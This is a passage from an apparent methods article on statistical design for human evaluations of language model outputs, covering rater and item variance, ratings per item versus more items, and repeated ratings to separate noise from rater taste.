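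On a seven-point scale, readers rated the tailored stories 0.58 points more relevant (95% interval 0.26 to 0.90) and 0.40 points more relatable (0.09 to 0.72). Letting the effect of tailoring vary by reader left both estimates unchanged but widened the intervals, as expected when everyone reads the same mix of stories. After Quan and colleagues adjusted for testing five outcomes, the p-value for relatability was already 0.047, so a slightly wider interval could push it above 0.05. They conclude that their checks support the result for relevance more consistently than the result for relatability.

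More than half of the ratings were 7s, so Quan and colleagues also analysed whether a story received the top score, which avoids treating the ratings as numbers. Tailoring roughly doubled the odds of a top score for both relevance and relatability, but neither result remained significant after adjusting for multiple outcomes.

The items are a bigger concern than the raters. All 31 people read the same two untailored stories, both about eating habits. If those stories were dull, or eating wasn't what most readers wanted to change, tailoring would look effective whoever the readers were. Neither a random slope for readers nor a larger number of readers would correct this. The study would need more untailored stories on a wider range of topics.

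Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, used many more items. They recruited 114 survivors of abuse involving technology, such as stalking through a phone, to rate four systems' answers to 45 questions, 180 answers in all. Each person rated five answers, and three or four people rated each answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average confidence that they could follow the advice was 2.35 for a chatbot called Aimee and 1.98 for one called Ruth.

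Prakash and colleagues tested the differences between systems with an ordinary analysis of variance and then with mixed models, which they describe as controlling for differences between questions, not between raters. If the answers were assigned to raters at random, leaving out rater severity wouldn't favour any system, and it would make the standard errors too large as often as too small. A rater intercept would probably have made the comparison more precise. Each person gave five ratings across four systems, which is too few to estimate individual preferences well, but with 114 people those preferences add little error to the averages.

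### More items or more ratings of each

An evaluator can also collect several ratings of each output or spread the same number of ratings over more outputs. This choice is separate from how many raters to recruit, because raters don't all have to see the same items. Each design in the table uses 3,000 ratings per system, and each rater scores both systems on every item they see.

| Raters | Items per rater | Different items | Ratings per output | Standard error, high variance | Standard error, low variance |
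|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

For comparing average scores, the best design has many raters, many items and one rating per output. With 30 raters, giving each rater different items reduces the error. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* similarly found that single ratings gave more stable rankings. This design's drawbacks are the cost of recruiting and training 300 people, and that it can't show whether two people agree about the same output.

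Two studies from 2026 seem to recommend the opposite. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated evaluations based on existing human ratings. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item often made it easier to tell two systems apart. With 1,000 items, the evaluation needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error.

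Homan and colleagues' result differs from the table because they studied a different task. Their systems produce ratings themselves, for example of how toxic a comment is, and the better system is the one whose ratings are closer to the human ratings. Suppose people's ratings of a comment average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.26. System A's responses follow the same distribution, while system B's average is 0.6. With one human rating and one response from each system, the expected absolute error is 0.29 for A and 0.30 for B, because the noise is large relative to the difference between the systems. Averaging 100 of each reduces the expected error to 0.03 for A and 0.10 for B. For the same total number of ratings, collecting more per item makes the expected difference between the systems' errors about six times as large, while the noise in the overall average changes much less.

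Whether more items or more ratings per item work better depends on the measure. When Homan and colleagues counted the share of items on which A came closer than B, more items were better. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) also found that the measure matters for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". For every dataset examined, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In the 2025 preprint by Pandita and colleagues, 500 ratings of the DICES safety data, at 80 per item, were enough to distinguish the systems by their full distribution of labels. Distinguishing them by accuracy against the majority label took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one per item.

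Accuracy probably favours single ratings because the simulation makes system B worse by changing some of its responses at random, and a majority vote over many responses hides random mistakes. A real system that always misses the same kind of harm would still miss it however many responses the evaluator collected. Pandita and colleagues say they didn't explore other kinds of error and couldn't afford to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

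Both studies assume that ratings of different items are independent. Homan and colleagues explain that this holds when a large pool of people rate at most one item each. The number of raters in the variance formula then equals the number of ratings, and the rater slopes add almost nothing to the variance. But most evaluators have the same people rate many items, and a later study by Pandita and colleagues found that tracking raters across items raised the p-values.

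The assumption matters just as much when people rate the systems' outputs. Suppose an evaluator collects ten ratings of each system's output on 100 items. In the high-variance setting, the standard error of the difference is 0.019 if 1,000 people each rate one item and 0.039 if the same ten people rate all 100. "Ten ratings per item" describes both designs, so evaluators should also report the total number of raters.

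### Rating the same output twice

Suppose a rater gives an answer a 3 when everyone else gives it a 5. The rater may have a settled objection to the answer or may have been distracted. The residual mixes the two unless the same person rates the answer again, because only a settled objection should produce a similar score the second time.

The calculation is short. If a rater's opinion doesn't change, the difference between the two scores contains only noise, once from each rating:

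noise variance = variance of (second score − first score) / 2

The high-variance residual has a standard deviation of 0.26 and a variance of 0.068. If the differences between repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the noise variance is 0.04/2 = 0.020. The other 0.048, about 70% of the residual variance, then comes from individual raters' taste for particular outputs.

Repeating a hundred ratings is enough to estimate the noise variance with a standard error of about 14%. Repeating every rating would be a poor use of the budget, since averaging two scores of the same output reduces only the noise. In this example, it would reduce the residual variance from 0.068 to 0.058, while rating a second output instead would halve its contribution, to 0.034.

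The timing of the second rating also matters. Raters who see an output again after five minutes may remember their first score and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a month, their standards may have changed. Language models used as raters can't remember their first score if each run starts afresh. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how annotators' own decisions vary, ran its language models in separate sessions with the same prompts.

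In *Consistency is key*, Abercrombie and colleagues propose using *intra-annotator agreement*, how consistently each person labels the same item, to separate the sources of variation in labels. There is little evidence of this kind for language model outputs. The few repeated scores in PRISM differed by 5.8 points out of 100 on average, which implies a noise standard deviation of at least 4 points. The standard deviation could be much higher, because the median difference was only 1 point, which suggests that a few large differences account for most of the average. The repeats also came from a single session, so memory may have made the scores more consistent.

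*VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to reconsider their judgements instead of making them afresh. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They later judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid. After they withdrew the labels they no longer stood by, an average of 1.5 different labels per pair remained. Some of the original disagreement was error, but some remained after this review. The method could miss mistakes that a fresh rating would reveal, because people may be reluctant to reject their own reasoning.
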